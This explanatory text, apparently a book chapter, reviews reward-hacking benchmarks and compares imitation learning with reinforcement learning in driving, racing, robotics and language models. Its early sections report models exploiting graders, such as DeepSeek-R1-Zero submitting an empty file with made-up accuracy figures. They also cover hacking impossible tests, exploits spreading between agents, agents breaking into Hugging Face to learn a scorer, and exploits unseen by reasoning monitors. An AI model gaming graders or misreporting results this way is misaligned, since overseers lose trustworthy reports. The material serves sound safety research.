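*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Each model worked in an isolated environment where it could run commands, write Python and edit files. The four families of tasks were processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Each family had six steps, which models attempted either separately or in chains where later steps needed the results of earlier ones.

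A program outside the environment recalculated the correct answers. Separately, a rule-based program searched the record of each run for exploits, such as reading answers from files meant for the grader, altering the evaluation or inventing intermediate results. A run could therefore be both correct and exploitative. In one task, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning, read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the classifier. The model then submitted an empty file along with made-up figures.

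Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of exploits on the standard tasks and on harder versions. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
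| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Every model exploited more on the harder versions, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest solutions get longer relative to the exploit. Exploit rates also rose sharply once chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first whose grading criteria the model can't check for itself, which may matter more than length alone. An exploit rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence about the rate on hard ones.

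Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, which usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time. Someone who monitors only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

The sample is small, with each model attempting 40 task instances outside the chains, ten from each family. Thaman scores steps separately, which would give 60 results per family. One exploit in 60 is 1.7%, but DeepSeek-V3's published rates for the four families are between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they can't be based on those 60 results alone. Steps from the same family also resemble each other, so confidence intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are large enough to hold despite these problems, but the order of models with similar rates means little.

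### Two models from one base

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pre-training, so they offer a better comparison than models from different companies. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. V3 exploited in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families.

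However, DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that V3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, V3's rewards combined fixed rules with scores from a model, and this stage was also used to align V3 with human preferences. R1-Zero had no supervised examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reward covered only whether an answer was correct and whether it followed a required format.

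The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists distillation from DeepSeek-R1 (training on R1's outputs) as part of V3's later training. V3 therefore learned partly by imitating a model that had been trained on reward. The comparison is between two whole training pipelines, as Thaman acknowledges, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Other companies' models fit the same pattern. The exploit rate for OpenAI's models rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the two models also differ in ability and training data. The two Claude 4.5 models had no exploits on the standard tasks, even though Thaman describes them as trained partly with reinforcement learning. The risk plausibly comes from long training on narrow measures of success, with little else in the training process to discourage shortcuts.

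### Leaky graders

Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment, with randomised intermediate outputs, a check after each step, strict formats, protected evaluation files and restricted access to other files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure was stricter boundaries around the evaluation, which reduced exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

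Hardening the environment removed opportunities for exploits without changing the models, so the result supports a claim only about these models in this environment. The same models could still exploit an environment that nobody has hardened. The rules that detect exploits may also miss new kinds. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, which suggests that they aren't common but doesn't rule out rare ones.

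Graders that allow hacking during a test can also teach it during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in coding environments whose graders it could exploit. They then gave it impossible tasks, with tests altered to contradict the instructions, so any submission that passed had to be a hack. On one set of these tasks, Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%.

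They repeated this with two versions of the model, each first trained to follow a written set of rules that included one against gaming evaluations. The rules in one set applied simply because they were in the document, while those in the other were derived from American interests. As a control, they trained each version by reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. They restored the tests before grading, so a program that edited them gained nothing.

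After training on hackable tasks, the two versions hacked 52% and 13% of the Impossible-LiveCodeBench tasks. After ordinary coding practice, the first version hacked 0.5%, the same as before the practice, and the second hacked 6.4%, more than before. On Impossible-SWEbench, ordinary practice lowered hacking in both versions.

This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on code always encourages hacking. It isn't conclusive, because each version had only one control run, and the control tasks differed from the hackable ones in more than the grader. As an exception, ordinary coding practice raised one version's hacking rate from 23% to 30% on a set of mostly written tasks with openly exploitable scoring rules.

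The rule against gaming evaluations did not stop the models from hacking the impossible coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about the rules into the reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that followed the rules, but hacking on these tasks did not fall. The models had been rewarded for saying the right thing in conversation and for exploiting graders in code, and they learned to do both.

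Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models with a leaky grader while tracking their pass rate on a stricter one. In all four, the pass rate on the leaky grader rose above the pass rate on the strict one. The models had already trained on documents about the testing environment, so they could have first learned of the exploits from text. The most common exploit differed from model to model, which makes it harder to predict a new model's behaviour from an old one's.

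### Does hacking lead to other misconduct?

A program that has learned to cheat in general would be much harder to vouch for than one that cheats only on coding tests. Khursheed and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether cheating generalises in this way. After training on hackable tasks, their models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated office scenarios, where the possible harms included leaking confidential documents. The models still almost never gave extreme answers to open-ended questions, such as calls for AI to rule over people.

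One version of the model also lied more under pressure. But ordinary coding practice had a similar effect, raising the rate of lying from 18.6% to 25.2% in one version and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. The increase may therefore have little to do with hacking. All these results come from one fairly small model after 50 training steps, so they don't show what happens in larger systems trained for longer.

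How far a learned behaviour spreads may depend on the instructions that accompany training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours (including reward hacking) and 15 opening instructions, and tested each under other instructions. The behaviour spread further when the training instruction put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Distance from the default state correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

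In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the program departs from a reference program, cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction tested. The program kept its gains in accuracy. A developer who tests only under the training instruction could underestimate or overestimate how far a learned behaviour has spread to other instructions.

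Hacking can also pass from one model to another without further training. Hu and colleagues gave models code written by another model that had learned to hack, as reference material for new tasks. All of this code had passed the leaky grader, whether or not it solved its own task. Several stronger models copied the exploit in many of their submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but the reviewing models sometimes rejected legitimate solutions.

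In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, which the company had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, according to a passage quoted by CyberScoop. It is not publicly known whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the question.

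### The right reward and the wrong aim

A program can also fail when its reward function is correct. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for bringing a parcel to the loading door, and the door was on the north wall in every building used for training. A robot that looks for the door and one that heads for the north wall would both earn full reward in training. In a new building with the door on the east side, the second robot would still avoid every obstacle but would take the parcel to the north wall.

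Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a program learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

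The cause resembles that of the brake-light failure in imitation, where two rules agree on nearly all the recorded data, except that here the two rules earn the same reward for nearly every parcel. If one training building in 1,000 had its door elsewhere, heading north would still earn 0.999 units per parcel on average. Ordinary variations in the robot's performance could easily hide the missing 0.001, so training would do little to favour the right aim.

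Goal misgeneralisation calls for a different check from reward hacking. When a program hacks its reward, the score stays high while the job goes undone, so the developer needs another measure of success. In the warehouse example, the reward drops to zero in the new building, so the developer can detect the fault from the reward, but only by testing there. Developers can make such tests more informative by separating things that always went together in training, for example by moving the door and leaving everything else in place.

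Language models can similarly carry a rewarded habit into the wrong setting. Zhao and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI in which training rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures when it was playing a nerdy character. The chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. This is closer to a misplaced habit than a mistaken aim, but the reward had again covered only some of the situations in which people used the program.

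### Same recipe, different program

Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different programs from the same starting point, data and reward. During training, the program chooses actions partly at random, and those choices determine what it experiences next, so small early differences can grow. Skalse and colleagues write that the results of deep reinforcement learning are often highly variable, and give this as one reason to define hackability without assuming that training finds the best program.

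In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems, and used the written rules to score some of the harmless prompts. In one version, they trained the same model three times with different random seeds. After 60 steps, one run gave harmful answers to 24% of the test requests and another to 70%. In their separate hacking experiment, they excluded one run because the model's reasoning was missing from most of its turns.

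Cloned driving programs also varied with the random seed, so this variation isn't unique to reward optimisation. But an imitator's training data stays fixed, while a reward optimiser generates new data as it learns, so chance can affect its result in more ways.

A few training runs provide little evidence about how the next one will turn out. If three independent runs are all acceptable, the 95% upper limit on the share of unacceptable runs is still 63%, since three acceptable runs in a row would happen 5% of the time even if 63% of runs were unacceptable. It takes 59 acceptable runs in a row to bring the limit below 5%. Few developers can afford to train a large model 59 times, so they have to test the program they intend to release, and test again whenever they retrain it.

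## Both methods tried on the same task

Results from different tasks can't show which method makes the more dependable program. It is more informative to train programs of the same kind by both methods on one task, with similar amounts of experience. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) did this with Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that researchers use to test planning methods.

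### Racetrack

A car on a grid must get from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the program can raise or lower the car's speed by one square per step, or leave it unchanged, in each of two directions, which gives nine actions. A car moving at five squares a step travels another ten squares before it can stop, so the program has to brake early. In the noisy version, the road is wet and the chosen action has no effect one time in ten.

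Each neural network took in 15 numbers (the car's position and velocity, and its distances from walls and goal) and had two hidden layers of 64 units. The demonstrator was A\*, a search algorithm that finds a route with the fewest steps. Passive imitators, trained by behaviour cloning, learned from about 100,000 of its choices. DAgger, which has the demonstrator label states the program reaches by itself, began with such an imitator and added another 100,000 labelled states. The reward learner had no demonstrator and played up to 100,000 games, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A discount factor of 0.99 per step made early finishes worth more.

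Gros and colleagues ran 10,000 games in each of six settings. When the program started at rest on the start line and the road was dry, every program reached the goal every time. In the other five settings, the reward learner succeeded most often. On the wet road, again from the start line, it reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger. DAgger generally did better than the passive imitators. But when the reward learner succeeded, it took more steps than any other program.

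When Gros and colleagues checked single decisions, the passive imitators still chose the best action most often. DAgger and the reward learner more often chose actions that made a crash unavoidable, yet they crashed less over whole games. Gros and colleagues attribute this to the routes the programs take. The imitators copy the quickest route, which passes close to walls at speed, where a small copying error causes a crash. If that route includes ten such moves and an imitator gets each one right 95% of the time, it survives 60% of games. A program that gets such moves right 90% of the time, but takes a route with only one of them, survives 90%. This explanation fits the results, but they inferred it from the totals and did not count how often each program entered dangerous positions.

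The two kinds of program also had different objectives. A\* minimises steps and never makes a mistake, so it has no reason to keep away from walls. The reward learner lost 50 units whenever one of its own mistakes caused a crash. Under its reward, a guaranteed finish in 15 steps is worth 86.9 and one in 20 steps is worth 82.6. If the shorter route carries a 5% risk of a crash, its value falls to about 80, and the longer route becomes better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying a flawless demonstrator can be dangerous for a program that makes mistakes. It is weaker evidence about imitation in general, because a demonstrator that kept further from the walls might have produced much safer imitators.

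The amounts of experience were not really equal either, since at 20 steps a game, 100,000 games contain two million decisions. On the other hand, Gros and colleagues reported the best program of each kind, and they chose from 120 neural networks for each imitation method but only eight for the reward learner.

### Racing cars with a careful demonstrator

Hamilton, Musau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, compared the two methods on one-tenth-scale cars. The demonstrator for imitation kept to the middle of the track. The reward depended only on progress around the track, with no penalty for driving close to a wall. Every program used the same network to steer at a fixed speed from nine laser-scanner distance readings.

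One imitator learned from recordings from a track called Porto, and another from recordings from three tracks. Two reward learners, which used the algorithms DDPG and SAC, practised only on Porto. On that track the reward learners covered about 143 metres in a simulated minute, compared with 121 to 125 for the imitators, because they cut the corners. The table gives the percentage of 30 simulated runs that ended without a collision.

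| Test | Imitator, one track | Imitator, three tracks | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Porto, 50% faster | 93 | 97 | 0 | 80 |
| Porto with traffic cones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Walker track | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Barca track | 83 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The three-track imitator had trained on Walker and Barca, so its scores there are weak evidence of how it would drive on new tracks. The reward learners cut corners, which left them less room for error when the car went faster, and both hit the wall at a sharp turn on Barca. But SAC was the only program that could avoid the cones. DDPG and SAC had the same reward, network and training track but failed on different tests, so neither can represent reward optimisation in general.

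On the real car, SAC averaged 61.8 metres in a minute and the one-track imitator 53.9. SAC also bumped the side of the track 4.7 times per run, while the imitator never touched it. In the simulated tests, each bump would have counted as a collision. DDPG and the three-track imitator drove into the side before completing the first turn in all ten of their runs. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that training on the extra recordings fitted the three-track imitator too closely to the simulator. They also found that some imitators with very low prediction error on held-out data couldn't complete a lap.

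Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the reward learners achieved their better performance by being less safe, which is roughly the reverse of the Racetrack result. This is probably because the careful behaviour came from the reward in Racetrack and from the demonstrator here. When choosing between the methods, it therefore matters whether the reward or the demonstrator allows for the program's mistakes. The hardware evidence is thin, since ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 26%.

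A second study on the same type of car tried the two methods separately and in sequence. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, trained imitators on 20,000 labelled samples and reward learners for 20,000 steps. Some reward learners started from random weights and others from an imitator trained on 3,000 samples. On an unfamiliar simulated track, programs trained by one method alone got no further than 16 metres, while those trained by both covered between 86 and 156 metres.

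Only one program completed a lap with the real car. It trained first with a version of DAgger in which the demonstrator takes over whenever the learner's action differs too much from the demonstrator's, and then on reward. A reward learner that started from a plain clone travelled 6.4 metres, no further than the clone. The reward learner that started from random weights travelled 5.3 metres, but it probably needed more than 20,000 steps, so this result is a poor measure of what reward optimisation can do.

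### From Waymo's recordings to recent driving systems

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, made a much larger comparison at the self-driving company Waymo. They cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments, and a separate model ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. The reward penalised getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.

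The table shows results for programs trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure means that the vehicle collided or left the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in a simulator to match both people's actions and the situations they get into. BC-SAC trains on the demonstrations and the reward together.

| Program | Failures on hardest 1% (%) | Failures on all segments (%) | Distance relative to human (%) |
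|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Both (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 40% fewer than reward alone. Across all segments together, MGAIL did slightly better than the combination, though the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. An imitator has plenty of examples of ordinary driving to learn from, so adding a reward helps less there.

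The combined program also drove less far than a human would have, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without greatly increasing failures. Also, the other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined program, another road user hit the car after it had left the human's recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions.

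More recent work supports the finding that a program's accuracy on recordings poorly predicts how well it drives. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) describes a clone with low validation loss that drove badly in closed-loop tests. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driving system, and tests it in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Longer training on recordings gave the smallest prediction error among a group of variants, but also added the most failures for which the program was at fault.

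Not all direct comparisons since 2025 favour reward by a wide margin. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) starts with a trained driving model and improves it using moments when a human took over. In five kinds of difficult scenario, imitating the human raised success to 75.30%, and fine-tuning on a learned reward raised it to 77.34%. If the scenarios were independent, each method would need about 3,300 of them to distinguish a gap this small from chance at 95% confidence. The paper's own method did better than both. The paper suggests that the reward version was held back because the driving model moved away from the trajectories on which the scoring network had trained. Learned rewards for language models have the same weakness.

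*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for programs that learned in simulated traffic without copying human trajectories. In one example, the car ahead slows to a stop. The clone drives straight into it, while the self-play program slows and steers around it. The paper attributes the crash to a lack of such moments in the recordings. But one of the self-play programs is itself a student trained with DAgger, so the comparison is partly between sources of training situations.

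The resources each method needs are a large factor in which one developers choose. According to *OPTED* (2026), reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and for a camera-based program, the simulator has to render new images at every step. *LaWanle* (2026) observes that most later-stage training of such driving models still uses recorded situations. When developers do use closed-loop reward training, they often start from a model trained by imitation. In *CLEAR* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning only adjusts the path and speed proposed by a model that has already learned from recordings.

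### When the demonstrator can see more

In a simulator, a developer can train an expert that sees the full state, such as every joint angle and velocity of a robot, and then train a second program to imitate it from camera images. This is called distillation. The developer can instead train the camera-based program directly on reward. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid.

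Without random disturbances, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks and learned faster than direct reinforcement learning. Plain behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but did worse on the other two. Song and colleagues also added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew. Giving the program more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer, but did not help distillation.

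Their theory explains why noise matters. Suppose each observation identifies the state correctly, except that with probability $\delta$ it may be misleading. If the system's movements are deterministic, earlier observations help to correct a misleading one. With unlimited data, a program that remembers the last $L$ observations and actions loses at most about

$$C\delta + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

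compared with the expert. Here $C$ is a constant, $H$ is the horizon, $S$ is the number of states and the total reward is at most 1. With $\delta = 0.001$, $H = 100$ and $S = 100$, the second term is 0.13 for $L = 4$ and 0.001 for $L = 6$.

If the system moves unpredictably, older observations may not reveal where it is now. Song and colleagues construct a case in which every camera-based program, however much it remembers, makes the probability of some event differ from its probability under the expert by at least order $\min(1, \delta H)$. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only has to find a good way of acting on what the camera shows, without reproducing the expert's behaviour.

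Suppose an expert driver can see an obstacle that the learned program can't. The expert steers right if the obstacle is on the left and left if it is on the right, without slowing down in either case. A program trained to imitate the expert can only guess which way the expert would steer. A program trained on reward can learn to slow down, which the expert never needed to do.

The choice of expert matters here as it did in Racetrack. For a test environment with a motor-noise level of 0.2, Song and colleagues distilled experts trained at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some experts trained at levels above 0.2 produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2. Those experts' actions were also easier to predict from the images.

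In Song and colleagues' tests, the clones' loss grew strongly with the horizon, even without motor noise. Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had little effect when cloning similar simulated robots, but their clones could in principle match the demonstrator exactly, whereas a camera-based program may not be able to. Song and colleagues suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, makes errors grow with the horizon.

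### Following a changed rule

The best-known comparison for language models is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a way through city streets. The model gave compass directions such as "north" in training, but the test instructions called for relative ones such as "left".

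Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of further computation. The table shows results under the changed rule, as the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly.

| Task | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
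| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when the appearance changed. When the navigation routes moved from New York to other cities, reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

The success of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model and on feedback during training. It failed when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without fine-tuning, because the model's rambling answers made it impossible to extract a reward. It failed to recover performance under the changed rule when it started from a model that had been fine-tuned too heavily. During training, a checker marked each answer right or wrong, and the model could then try again. Performance on the changed card rule improved by 5.99 percentage points with ten checks per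 problem, but by only 0.48 with one.

The collapse from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions whatever the instructions asked for. The instructions never varied in training, so the model could ignore them without penalty. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by varying the instructions during fine-tuning. The models then coped with new variants. When the examples also included step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests, including on harder problems. This doesn't overturn the original finding, because the reward-trained models had also seen only one rule.

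The amount of data also affects the result. With eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, reinforcement learning has 80,000 responses to learn from, while a fine-tuning set may contain only one answer per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that fine-tuning generalised much better when it used as many correct responses as reinforcement learning did. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when they matched the total number of attempts, and better still when they also mixed data from several sources. They tested only the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, so their experiments don't show what would happen with Chu and colleagues' model. They do show that which method does better can depend on whether the two are given equal computation or equal data.

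*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons varied in training length and in whether the examples included long reasoning. Many also started from models already trained to follow instructions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new stage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats reinforcement learning as generalising better, but tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

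### Keeping old abilities

A model that learns a new task can become worse at other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task they tried dozens of settings of both methods to compare models that performed similarly on the new task. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty.

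As performance on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with fine-tuning. The drop from fine-tuning was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large fall in the other scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this as

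$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. A curve based on this number alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). A developer can calculate it without any data from old tasks, which is useful for deciding what to retest. But an assurance case can't rely on it in place of the retest, because 29% of the variation remains unexplained.

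To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem in which a small network sees a picture of a digit and must answer with any even digit if the pictured one is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the network already tends to give, while fine-tuning pulls it towards the labels in the data, even if it would rarely have chosen them. When they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers and fine-tuned on those, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a reward-trained model matched reinforcement learning. The responses used in training therefore seem to matter more than the training method.

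### What prevents a verdict

Programs that learned from situations their own actions led to usually did better than plain clones. DAgger did better in Racetrack and in the robot simulations, and MGAIL did better in Waymo's tests, although neither trained on a designed reward. Some of the advantage that researchers credit to reward may therefore come from practice. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give an imitator and a reward learner the same practice and vary only the feedback, showing the imitator the demonstrator's action and giving the reward learner a score.

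The feedback in these studies differed in content as well as form. A\* chose routes without regard to their danger, Hamilton and colleagues' reward left out the danger of cutting corners, and Waymo's reward left out progress. A developer could change any of these, and a different method might then perform better. There is also no agreed way to equate a labelled example, a simulated game and an hour of computation, so two experiments can both be described as giving the methods equal resources and still favour different methods.

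Most of the tests also used rewards that were hard to cheat. A program can easily detect a wall collision or an incorrect sum, so these tasks favour reward optimisation. They show little about how the methods would compare on work that is hard to score, such as the office tasks where DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited its graders far more often than DeepSeek-V3.

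## Optimising reward while staying close to demonstrations

When developers train a language model by imitation and then by reward, they usually penalise it for behaving differently from the version trained by imitation alone. They intend the reward to improve on the demonstrator's performance and the penalty to prevent behaviour the demonstrator would never show.

### The penalised objective

Let $\pi_0$ be a frozen copy of the imitator, and let $r(x)$ be the reward for a complete response $x$. Training maximises

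$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two programs behave identically, and infinite if $\pi$ ever gives a response that $\pi_0$ never would. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

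Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider the case where $\beta$ is zero. The best program then gives only the highest-scoring response, or a few that tie. A program asked for a story would always tell the same one, even if the reward were perfect.

When $\beta$ is positive, the best program is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

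where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's complete runs.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The table applies the formula to the three time-outs in the server example, where the learned reward badly overrated a rare 0.1-second time-out.

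| $\beta$ | Share of 0.1-second time-outs | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator only | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.11 |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the imitator as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the optimised program as the posterior. Each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e$, so the reward counts as strong evidence when $\beta$ is small.

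On this view, a developer first chooses a target distribution and then trains a model to approximate it. An assurance case needs a separate claim for each step, because a model that swears may be matching a target that includes swearing or failing to match one that excludes it. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, so the Bayesian reading doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

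### What a limit on divergence assures

Suppose the final program is within $k$ nats of the imitator, and some event has probability $p$ under the imitator and $u$ under the final program. Sorting runs by whether the event happens can't increase the divergence, so

$$u\log\frac{u}{p} + (1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{1-p} \;\le\; k.$$

The sum $u\log u+(1-u)\log(1-u)$ is never below $-\log 2$, and $-(1-u)\log(1-p)$ is never negative. This leaves

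$$u \;\le\; \frac{k+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

For an event that happens in one in a million of the imitator's runs, the limit is about 12% at $k=1$ and 77% at $k=10$. These limits are only slightly above the 9.5% and 76% obtained by solving the first inequality exactly, and some program reaches each of those exact values. To keep the event's probability below one in a thousand, the divergence would have to be less than about 0.006 nats.

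The imitator's own errors add to this. In the earlier example with 10,000 recorded runs, a disaster that happened in one in a million of the demonstrator's runs could happen in up to 0.4% of the imitator's. Allowing the optimised program one nat of divergence from the imitator raises the limit to about 30%.

These figures use the divergence over a whole run. An average of 0.01 nats per word-fragment adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 fragments. Averaging over prompts can hide large departures. If the average is 1 nat, the program could be 10 nats from the imitator on a tenth of prompts and identical to it on the rest.

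Choosing $\beta$ limits $k$ indirectly. Any program that does at least as well as the imitator on the penalised objective diverges from the imitator by at most the range of the reward divided by $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that is 10 nats. The exact optimum has a stronger guarantee, since it multiplies no probability by more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator then has a probability of at most about 2.2%, whereas the 10-nat limit alone only keeps it below 77%. Real training only approximates the optimum, so a developer would need evidence of how close it came before using the 2.2% figure.

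The same arithmetic limits what optimising the reward can achieve. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if the reference program produces rewarded runs rarely enough, the optimal program stays close to it. In the extreme case, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference never succeeds on a prompt, no program with finite divergence from it succeeds either. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so this second result usually can't rule out harmful behaviour.

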